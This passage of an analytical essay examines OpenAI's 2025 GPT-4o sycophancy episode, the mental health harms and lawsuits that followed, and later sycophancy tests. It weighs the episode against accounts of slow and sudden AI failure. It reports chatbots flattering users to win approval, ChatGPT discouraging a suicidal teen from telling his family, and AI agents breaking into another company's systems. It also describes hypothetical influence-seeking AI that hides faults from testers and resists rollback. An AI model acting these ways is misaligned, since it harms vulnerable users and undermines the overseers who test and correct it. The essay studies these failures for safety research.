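GPT-5 seems to have changed substantially after its release. In mid-August, an automated benchmark called SpiralBench recorded about ten times as much harmful as protective behaviour from GPT-5 through the API. In early October, the Princeton team used the same 14 opening prompts and found roughly the reverse. The update of 3 October may be the reason. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that more than 170 mental health experts helped with the update, and that it reduced answers that fell short of the company's standards by 65–80%.

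An 80% reduction is hard to interpret without the starting rate, because it could be a fall from 50% to 10% or from 1% to 0.2%. Georgetown Law (2025) objected in November that OpenAI had not explained its October figures in enough detail or committed to publishing more on a regular schedule, so later figures might not be comparable.

Clinicians were more positive about GPT-5. In October 2025, Common Sense Media, a child-safety group, and psychiatrists at a Stanford lab compared it with GPT-4o. Nina Vasan, who directs the lab, told the Times that GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems and gave advice suited to the condition. But it could not detect harmful patterns over a long conversation. OpenAI replied that it had made its safeguards in long conversations more reliable. Researchers at MIT also found that GPT-5 handled simulated crises much better, but it still faltered when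 users described feeling addicted to chatbots.

### Pressure to win users back

In the same month, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees. Four employees told the Times that Turley described "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and said the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users. The message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

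OpenAI could meet such a goal without flattering anyone, for instance by making ChatGPT faster or better at finding information. But daily return was one of the measures on which HH had done better in April. By then OpenAI had built sycophancy tests that could detect a model like HH, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries do not report that anyone relaxed them to meet the goal.

People at OpenAI already knew about the risk. In 2020 the company's researchers studied Replika, an app built on its technology whose users often fell in love with their chatbots. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI at the time, told the Times that training chatbots to keep people coming back was risky and that some harm to users had been foreseen.

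According to the business site TechRound, an OpenAI update to GPT-5.3 in mid-March 2026 reduced "teaser-style phrasing", in which ChatGPT hinted at something more to come with openings such as "You'll never believe…". The habit looks like a product of rewarding continued conversation or return visits, but its origin is unclear. ChatGPT could equally have picked it up from examples, since much of the web is written that way. A test for excessive praise or agreement would probably have missed these teasers, because they involve neither.

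### From GPT-5.4 to GPT-6

By autumn 2026, GPT-4o's successors had a better reputation, but users still disagreed about whether ChatGPT flattered them. In September, TechRadar's writer described newer versions as feeling less relentlessly agreeable in *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’*, and asked whether the flattery had gone or only become harder to spot. Steven Adler had raised the same possibility in 2025.

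*Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) compares how sycophantic ten models' replies seemed in scenarios about conflicts at work and in personal life. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored lowest. GPT 5.4 was in the low to middle range, with Claude Opus 4.7 and Kimi K2.6, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, GLM 5.1 and Doubao Seed 1.8 were among the highest. OpenAI was therefore no longer an obvious offender by industry standards. But a middling rank is weak evidence of how often GPT 5.4 flatters people, since all ten models might do it too much.

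Many of the models were more sycophantic about personal conflicts than about work conflicts. People also seem to reward sycophancy most in personal conflicts, judging by the Chatbot Arena votes and Cheng's experiments. This does not prove that ratings taught the models the behaviour, because supportive replies are common in human writing about personal troubles and a model could learn the pattern from text alone.

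Another 2026 study, of older models, shows that the problem was never confined to GPT-4o. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models*, Jittham (2026) asked six models whether 200 hotel reviews were genuine or fake, then contradicted each answer. OpenAI's o3 gave up a correct answer in 18% of trials, and its GPT-4.1 did so in 13%. Average accuracy across the six models fell by 6.3 percentage points. The size of that fall is doubtful because the models switched from right to wrong in 19.4% of trials and from wrong to right in 6.1%, which should have lowered accuracy by about 13 points. The first answers may have been more accurate in those trials than in the separate baseline run. Judging reviews is also so hard that a model might reasonably defer to a confident user.

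Researchers at the University of Cincinnati and Texas A&M found that repeated pushback could even get chatbots to accept that the Earth is flat. TWiT.tv's *Will AI Tell You When You're Wrong?* (2026), which discusses the work, reports a university comment that AI companies have made substantial changes since the study, so newer models may resist pushback better.

OpenAI's tests have become more like real conversations. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, a safety report OpenAI published on 3 September 2026, describes tests in which simulated users held long conversations about mental health, self-harm and emotional reliance, and adapted to the model's replies. Graders checked every reply instead of only the last. Astra did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on all three subjects. These tests match the failure of April 2025 much more closely than a fixed set of prompts does, although a reply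 can comply with OpenAI's policies on emotional reliance and still overpraise a business plan.

Progress on sycophancy from GPT-5 to GPT-6 is hard to measure. OpenAI warns in the Astra report that scores from different reports are generally unsuitable for direct comparison because its policies, prompts and graders change. A difference between GPT-5's sycophancy score and a later model's is therefore not reliable evidence of a trend unless OpenAI ran both models on the same test. Other safety scores are no substitute. For GPT-5.5 Instant, OpenAI reports how often the model avoided output that its policies disallow, but those policies don't forbid excessive praise of a bad poem.

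Outside judgements can also differ sharply from the company's. OpenAI found that Astra improved on its predecessor in all six categories of its tests for users under 18, including emotional reliance. A month later, Common Sense Media called ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk and said it had failed in five key areas (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*). Both could be right, because OpenAI compared one model with another, while Common Sense Media judged whether the product was safe enough for teenagers.

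### Which promises outsiders can check

OpenAI's promise to offer a choice of personalities is the easiest to verify, because anyone with an account can see the options. The company also tested for sycophancy at least once, as promised, since it published scores for GPT-5 just over three months after the rollback. It has announced some changes of tone that it might once have made silently, such as the removal of teasers from GPT-5.3, but outsiders cannot easily tell whether it announces every such change.

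OpenAI's promise to let behaviour problems block a launch is only partly verifiable. Some behaviour tests can now stop a model from being used inside the company, and GPT-6 Astra had to pass them before staff could use it. OpenAI introduced these tests after its AI agents broke into another company's systems, so they mainly concern models that exceed their authority or deceive people. They don't show what OpenAI would do if, as in April 2025, a few testers felt that a popular new version was slightly too eager to please.

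Two other promises depend on decisions that outsiders never see. OpenAI said it would give more weight to hands-on testers, but only a published case in which testers overruled good metrics would show that it had. It also said it would weight long-term satisfaction heavily. Outsiders would need to know how the company measures satisfaction and how much of the reward depends on it to check that.

It is also unclear whether OpenAI still trains its models on thumbs ratings. Mark Chen's remarks in July 2025 suggest that the practice continued for at least a while after the rollback. That August, the company mentioned a change in how it used feedback, which could have been anything from removing the thumbs signal to cleaning the data. In the Astra report, OpenAI mentions improvements to its grading during reinforcement learning and describes teaching the model its written rules through varied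 examples. Neither statement rules out a reward for responses predicted to get a thumbs-up.

The same report describes a safer use of feedback. OpenAI takes conversations in which users flagged a factual error, gives them to the new model and checks whether it makes the same error or a different one. The user's complaint only helps select the test question, and the new answer gets no credit for being likeable. The method works better for factual questions than for personal advice, which is much harder to check.

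### Mental health crises and lawsuits

The most serious reports about ChatGPT in 2025 concern people who became delusional or suicidal while using it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them were hospitalised and three died. Others spent weeks convinced of things ChatGPT had told them. An accountant in New York believed he was living in a computer simulation, and a recruiter in Toronto believed he had discovered a formula that would break the internet.

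These cases can't be attributed as a group to the April update, which was live for about five days. The Times describes people returning for many hours a day throughout the spring and summer. As a rough illustration, if 50 crises had begun at random between GG's release on 27 March and GPT-5's on 7 August, about two would have begun during those five days. Even if the April update had been five times as dangerous as the other versions, it would account for only about eight. In reality, a crisis has no clear first day, because a delusion can build over weeks of conversation with more than one version of the model.

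The best-documented death also involves conversations that began before the update. Adam Raine, a teenager in California, started talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March 2025 and died in April. According to the Times, ChatGPT periodically suggested a crisis hotline but also discouraged him from telling his family. When his parents sued in August, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations. That is a different fault from excessive praise, though the two could make each other worse, because a model that agrees too readily may be more likely to abandon its safeguards as a conversation goes on.

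A list of cases also cannot show how many crises ChatGPT caused. Some of these people might have become ill anyway, and someone in the early stages of mania may use a chatbot more because of the illness. A study by OpenAI and MIT, which surveyed more than 4,000 users and followed 981 people for a month, had the same limitation. The heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, but loneliness could have led to heavy use as easily as the reverse.

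OpenAI has better data than anyone else, but in the spring of 2025 its investigators were searching for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, and not yet for signs of distress among users. After GPT-5's release, its safety team estimated from a sample of conversations that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.15% showed potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With 800 million weekly users, that is 560,000 and 1.2 million people. Without similar estimates from before, during and after the April update, these numbers cannot show whether the update made anything worse.

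Altman wrote that serious problems could arise for "a very small percentage of users in mentally fragile states". Mental health professionals told the Times that this may understate the risk, because studies suggest that 5% to 15% of people are prone to delusional thinking. The two claims are partly about different groups, since most people prone to delusions will not develop one from using a chatbot. But a small percentage of ChatGPT's users is still a very large number of people. Williams and colleagues also showed in simulation that a model can learn to single out a small susceptible group.

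By November 2025 OpenAI faced five wrongful-death lawsuits. In their complaint, the Raines also criticize the company's testing, which *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, citing legal filings, calls woefully inadequate. Lawsuits could force OpenAI to disclose unpublished internal records, including how it weighed user approval against safety. They are less likely to isolate the effect of the April update, because a family whose relative talked to ChatGPT for months does not need to prove which version of GPT-4o answered on a particular day.

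## Whether the episode fits the stories of gradual AI failure

Paul Christiano, who had helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, published the essay *What failure looks like* in March 2019. It describes a slow failure, in which society gets what it can measure and loses what it wanted, and a sudden one, in which AI systems that seek influence cause a breakdown. Christiano wrote that the usual picture of an AI catastrophe, in which a malicious system takes its creators by surprise, was probably wrong.

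### Christiano's slow and sudden failures

Christiano expects AI to become much better at easily measured goals than at others, because machine learning is trial and error on an enormous scale, and trial and error suits goals that people can measure over a short time. For example, somebody who wants a voter called Bob to vote for Alice can try many kinds of persuasion and keep the ones that work. The same method doesn't work for helping Bob decide whether he should vote for Alice, because no quick result shows whether the help was any good.

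Some of the goals Christiano contrasts could apply to a chatbot. Persuading people is easier than helping them find out what is true, and raising their reported satisfaction with life is easier than helping them live well.

In the slow failure, companies, police forces and legislatures rely more and more on systems that pursue measurable proxies. The proxies work at first, but eventually companies make most of their profit by manipulating customers, and police forces create a false sense of security by suppressing complaints. People fix the early failures by improving the proxies and adding restrictions. But society becomes too complex for human reasoning to fix directly, so the repairs also come to depend on trial and error aimed at something measurable. People may never all agree that things have gone wrong, because they do get richer for a while, and a state that slows down falls behind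 its rivals.

A sceptical reply, *Critiquing "What failure looks like"*, takes the argument to be that easily measured goals are always easier to pursue, but that the gap is much larger for machine learning than for people and their institutions. Organisations were chasing bad metrics long before AI, so the April update does not by itself show that AI makes the problem worse.

The sudden failure starts with training, which keeps whatever behaviour scores well. A system that wanted influence for its own purposes would score well too, since pleasing its trainers is a good way to gain influence. Such systems would seem useful and harmless until society depended on them so heavily that it couldn't recover if many failed at once. Christiano thinks the breakdown would probably come during a war, a cyberattack or some other crisis.

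### What keeps institutions serving people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), published three months before the April update, adds an explanation of why society might lose the ability to correct itself. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well largely because they depend on them. Pay for work has made up about 60% of American GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. People also steer institutions deliberately, for instance by voting or choosing what to buy, but much of their power to do so depends on being needed.

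If AI replaced people in most of these roles, institutions would have less reason to serve them, even if no AI system sought power. Competition would speed this up, because firms that insisted on close human oversight would lose business to firms that did not. Failures in one area would spread to others. For example, a company that grew rich by replacing workers could use its money to influence the law and public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues therefore think that making each AI system do what its designers intend would not be enough to prevent this.

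The paper's discussion of culture is the part closest to the ChatGPT episode. Most people cannot get unlimited affection, patience and understanding from other people, but AI can supply something like it. A/B tests have already helped make online content more addictive, and AI could find human weaknesses faster than such tests do. Society would need time to develop what the paper calls cultural "antibodies", as it slowly did against spam and social media addiction.

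The likelihood of these scenarios is disputed. *Gradual disempowerment*, a profile by the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours, calls the problem potentially very important but notes disagreement about how serious it is. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume technology will keep progressing without interruption while humans gradually lose power.

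### Who has made the connection

Several writers treat the April update as a sign of something larger, though none seems to have compared it with Christiano's essay. Mowshowitz's *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem* (2025) comes closest. It counts the episode among several "warning shots" and says that testing for every foreseeable fault will not be enough once AI is superintelligent, but it mentions neither Christiano nor Kulveit. *M-CARE* (2026), which describes faults in AI models in the style of medical case reports, calls the update a case of Goodhart's law. *Position* (2026), which argues for optimizing language models for people's well-being, cites it as a sign that such failures are not a rare edge case. Both papers make claims about chatbots, which can fail in this way without society losing control of anything.

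Sharma and colleagues directly connect thumbs ratings with gradual disempowerment, and two of them, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also co-wrote the Kulveit paper. They expect people to face competition from teams of humans and AI assistants before they face it from AI working alone. If the assistants distort their users' beliefs or choices but the teams still win because they are more efficient, a growing share of important work will stop reflecting what people value. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave an above-average share of thumbs-up to conversations with this risk, which suggests that training on ratings could make the problem worse. However, this evidence comes from Claude, not from the April update.

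According to *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), Elon Musk's company xAI measures sycophancy and deception as tendencies that might, hypothetically, add to the risk of losing control of AI.

That the April update is a small real case of the slow failure is therefore a hypothesis. It becomes easier to test when divided into six claims:

1. Developers optimize what they can measure.
2. The measure comes apart from what people want.
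3. Organizations trust the measure over the people who notice a problem.
4. The measure makes the fault hard to see.
5. Competition and users' attachment get in the way of a correction.
6. People become less able to correct such faults as time goes on.

### Optimizing approval

The episode supports the claim that developers optimize what they can measure. OpenAI put thumbs ratings into the reward, and according to the Times it chose HH partly because users came back to it more often. OpenAI called even its offline evaluations, which did not depend on users, "a proxy for how useful our model is". But OpenAI also had a written standard of good behaviour and paid experienced people to judge whether each model met it.

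The measure also diverged from what OpenAI wanted. People in the A/B test liked a model that broke the company's rule against flattery, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. What users wanted is less clear, since some enjoyed the praise and later campaigned to get GPT-4o back. Cheng's experiments suggest that a person can like a chatbot without benefiting from it.

However, Christiano's argument requires the gap to grow as optimization gets stronger. The April update doesn't show whether it did, because OpenAI has not compared versions trained with different weights on thumbs ratings. Meta's experiment with hearts is better evidence. As the weight on hearts increased, users left more hearts and the model's helpfulness score fell.

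### Overruling the testers

The launch decision is the best-documented part of the episode that fits the stories of gradual AI failure. Some of OpenAI's testers felt that something was wrong with the update, but the company released it because the metrics looked good.

But OpenAI favoured the metrics over the testers' judgement for only a few days. By Sunday, it had given more weight to complaints and staff monitoring than to the favourable test results, and it later promised to let testers' concerns block a launch. OpenAI also overruled the testers for a different reason than the one Christiano gives. He expects human judgement to lose influence because it can no longer compete with strategies that machines have refined by trial and error. In April the testers' judgement was better than the metrics, but OpenAI gave it too little weight. A company can fix that by changing its rules, but no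 rule would help if the testers could no longer tell a good model from a bad one.

Whether the measure made the fault hard to see depends on how strong a claim is meant. *Institutional AI* (2026), a paper on how to govern groups of AI agents, observes that sycophancy "hides inside helpfulness". Agreeable answers look kind and cooperative, so they pass the usual tests of helpfulness. This fairly describes OpenAI's A/B test, in which the fault probably improved the score.

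Christiano describes a worse failure, in which optimization damages people's ability to notice problems. In his example, a police force fails to count unsolved crimes and also discourages victims from reporting them. Nothing comparable happened in April. Users could post whatever ChatGPT told them, and OpenAI's staff could read the posts.

For individual users, flattery can have a somewhat similar effect. Sharma and colleagues looked at Claude users who had acted on false beliefs that the chatbot had confirmed, for instance by confronting supposed conspirators or ending relationships. Most still held the belief and expressed no regret. In this way, the April update may have kept some users from complaining, but enough others recognized the flattery and did complain. The claim therefore holds for OpenAI's tests but not for the public.

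### Competition and attachment

In April, competition helped correct the fault. Flattery made ChatGPT less useful for ordinary work, and its users could switch to other chatbots. Mowshowitz saw this as good news because it gave AI companies a strong commercial reason to fix sycophancy in the short to medium term. It also fits the argument by Kulveit and colleagues that institutions stay responsive to people when they depend on them, since OpenAI needed its customers and so had to listen when they complained.

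Competition made correction harder in a less obvious way when OpenAI decided how far to roll back the model. It kept GG, despite signs that GG was sycophantic too, because going back further would have meant losing other improvements. The "Code Orange" of October 2025 was a later sign of the same competitive pressure.

Attachment appeared only in August, when complaints from users who missed GPT-4o led OpenAI to bring it back. Kulveit and colleagues had expected people to become attached to AI that offered limitless patience and affection. But this attachment only delayed the correction, since GPT-5 stayed the default and OpenAI eventually retired GPT-4o. It is also unclear how many of these users missed the flattery and how many missed GPT-4o's humour, its writing style or what they were used to. So the episode only partly supports the claim that competition and attachment resist correction,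 and the support comes mostly from the months after the April update.

### Whether correction gets harder

In stories of gradual AI failure, a series of product failures becomes a catastrophe because people become less able to correct faults. The April update does not support that claim, since the evidence suggests that OpenAI got better at correcting this particular fault. The company took about three days to recognise the problem and one more to replace the model. It then built the sycophancy tests it had lacked, and GPT-5 was less sycophantic than GPT-4o both in the company's tests and in a Princeton-led study.

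OpenAI's remedies resemble an early stage of the process Christiano describes. He predicted that people would respond to failures by improving their proxies, and that the improved process would still optimize for something easily measured, "potentially over longer timescales". OpenAI's promise to give more weight to long-term satisfaction fits that description, and users can be satisfied for years with advice that doesn't help them.

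Correction has also become partly automatic, since language models now play the users in some of OpenAI's safety tests and grade many of the answers. Christiano would expect this to become a weakness once people can no longer check the graders. For now it is mostly a strength, because a grader can read far more conversations than OpenAI's testers could, and people can still check a sample of its verdicts. But automatic grading is not very reliable, since in the Meta audit different language models often gave different verdicts on which of two answers was more agreeable.

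To show that correction was getting harder, researchers would need to follow many faults over several years. They could record how long each one went unnoticed, how long it took to repair, who found it, and how much the company lost by going back to an older model. If AI failure is gradual, these measures should get worse over time, but the April update provides only one observation of each.

### Objections and replies

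Many people who followed the episode saw an ordinary defect. Willison wrote of "behavioral bugs", and Lambert, in his newsletter Interconnects, called the update a case study of "a slightly borked model". One reply is that most bugs make a product's metrics worse. An app that crashes loses users, for example, and the company finds out. The fault in the April update seems to have improved the metrics, which is why OpenAI launched the update.

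Christiano also expects the early stages to look ordinary, like corporate lobbying or employees who serve their own interests instead of their employer's. The episode can therefore fit his account even if it looks ordinary. But if the slow failure begins with events that would happen anyway, those events provide little evidence about whether the rest will follow.

An example with invented numbers shows how little. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that Christiano's slow failure will happen unless people act to prevent it. If it will, they are 95% sure that an AI company would have had an embarrassing failure of this kind by 2025. If it won't, they are still 85% sure, because companies have always misused metrics. After the April update, their estimate should rise to

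(0.20 × 0.95) / (0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 0.85) ≈ 0.22, or 22%.

Someone who had thought that no serious AI company would make such a mistake should change their mind by more.

Christiano writes that people will overcome such problems "for a while", so the quick reversal does not contradict him, though it looks like stronger evidence against the comparison because people can't usually undo a catastrophe in a day. The reversal doesn't confirm his view either, since people who think companies will always be able to fix these faults would have predicted it too. OpenAI also reversed only part of the problem, since GG apparently flattered people as well.

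A related objection is that the flattery was easy to see. People laughed at it, whereas gradual failure depends on faults that nobody can clearly identify. Goedecke anticipated this during the episode. He argued that users rebelled because the new GPT-4o was bad at being sycophantic, "coming on too strong and breaking the illusion", at least for engineers who knew AI well. The same commercial incentives would have applied to a subtler model, without the backlash, so on this view the public hears mainly about the clumsy failures.

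Such an argument can wrongly turn an absence of complaints into evidence of a hidden problem, so it needs support from studies that can detect sycophancy when users don't. *Invisible Saboteurs* is a small example, in which most of the students failed to notice that one of their chatbots was endorsing their mistakes.

*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) gives another reason an obvious fault might become less obvious. A system that can only talk gains power over events as its user stops questioning what it says, and its own answers affect how quickly that happens. A check before launch may find that no single answer can do much harm, but later conversations will change how much harm an answer can do. A flattering reply that looks absurd in a screenshot may look different to someone who has talked to the model every day for months.

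Some critics could accept all this and still object that nobody knows what caused the flattery, since OpenAI's explanation changed twice in about a week. *M-CARE* describes an overweighted feedback signal as the established cause, but the evidence doesn't establish that. It also says GPT-4o was not pathologically sycophantic before the update, which is hard to reconcile with the complaints about GG.

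If thumbs ratings did little during training, the April update is a poor example of a model learning to exploit a proxy, but it is still an example of a company choosing and launching a model because of a misleading measure. Both OpenAI and its employees describe the launch that way. John Pressman, an AI researcher whom Mowshowitz quotes, thought the public's ignorance was a bigger problem than the behaviour. The failure was alarming if OpenAI had taken every reasonable precaution, but if it had been careless, better practice might prevent the next one. Mowshowitz concluded that OpenAI had made large, avoidable mistakes and found this encouraging.

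The hardest objection to answer is that one episode cannot show a trend. Sharma and colleagues provide the best available data on change over time, from rated Claude conversations between late 2024 and late 2025. The share of these conversations that could seriously distort a user's beliefs, values or actions rose over the year, particularly from about June, but stayed below 10%. The share also rose within the riskiest subjects, so a shift towards those subjects cannot fully explain the increase.

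But the people who gave ratings may have changed too. As models made fewer basic mistakes, users had less reason to complain, so conversations about personal troubles could have become a larger share of those rated. Users may also have grown more willing to confide in Claude. Sharma and colleagues could not separate these explanations. Meanwhile, OpenAI's models became less sycophantic from GPT-4o to GPT-5. Neither series measures whether people are losing the ability to correct AI, so neither answers the objection.

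### No evidence for a sudden breakdown

Nothing in the episode fits the sudden failure that Christiano describes. There is no sign that the updated model was pursuing influence, or that it behaved well during testing in order to reach the public. A model with such a plan would have had good reason to hide its flattery from OpenAI's testers, but they noticed that something was off. The updated model also did nothing to prevent its removal.

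GPT-4o's sycophancy can be explained without a hidden aim, because a model rewarded for pleasing people would learn to please them. It only superficially resembles the behavior of the influence-seeking systems Christiano describes, which might at first try to make people feel happy. The people who campaigned to restore GPT-4o were defending a product they liked, as people have defended discontinued drinks and cancelled television shows, and no evidence suggests that the model had been trying to recruit them.

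The sudden failure also requires society to depend on AI so heavily that it could not survive many systems failing together. In April 2025, replacing ChatGPT's default model over 24 hours caused no wider disruption. The episode did not test whether influence-seeking systems will arise, so none of this is evidence that they never will.

### Having an earlier version to restore

OpenAI could reverse the update quickly because it released GPT-4o in separate versions. The previous version still existed, hundreds of millions of people had used it for a month, and it ran on the same equipment. The clear release date also helped people recognise the fault, because ChatGPT's manner changed noticeably within a day or two.

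Frequent retraining on users' behaviour would remove some of these advantages. Cursor can release a new version of Composer every five hours. At that pace, OpenAI could have released 19 versions between the start of the April rollout on Thursday and the start of the rollback on Monday. If the rate of flattering answers started at 3% and each version multiplied the odds of one by 1.05, the rate would be about 3.1% after the first update, about 7% after 19 updates and about 24% after ten days.

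No single update in this example would look alarming. OpenAI would need to grade more than 200,000 conversations with each version to detect the first increase reliably, but comparing the latest version with the one from ten days earlier would take fewer than a hundred. A company that retrains often should therefore compare each new version with a fixed older one as well as with its immediate predecessor. Tracking the right metric over time can also work. Jackson and colleagues caught Composer's growing reluctance to edit code this way before it became severe.

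A short cycle also limits what a company can reward, because nobody can measure long-term satisfaction in five hours. If OpenAI retrained a product every five hours and waited a month to find out whether people were better off, it would have retrained the product 144 times by then. The rewards would therefore tend to come from quick reactions, the kind OpenAI blamed in its first account.

Fast retraining also lets a company release a repair within hours, and if it saves old versions, it can roll back to one. But it can be hard to decide how far back to go. Mowshowitz suggests that once a model has learned a bad habit from its rewards, the company may have to return to a version that predates the habit, which could be very expensive. With gradual drift there may be no obvious version to choose, and each step back gives up useful improvements. OpenAI faced a mild form of this choice in April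 and kept GG.

Customized models would make comparison harder still. Jackson and colleagues are exploring versions of Composer adapted to particular organizations or kinds of work. If every group of users had its own continually changing model, a fault might affect only one group, and fewer people would be able to notice it. The April update reached everyone at once, so users could compare screenshots and see that others had the same problem.

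Even a perfect record of old versions would not be enough in the situation Christiano fears. In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), he said that in a world that had handed most of its work to AI, eventually "you're not going to be able to roll back those changes". His reason was that almost everyone doing anything in the world, by which he mostly meant AI systems, would oppose a rollback. In April 2025, by contrast, OpenAI, its staff and its most vocal users all wanted the old model back.
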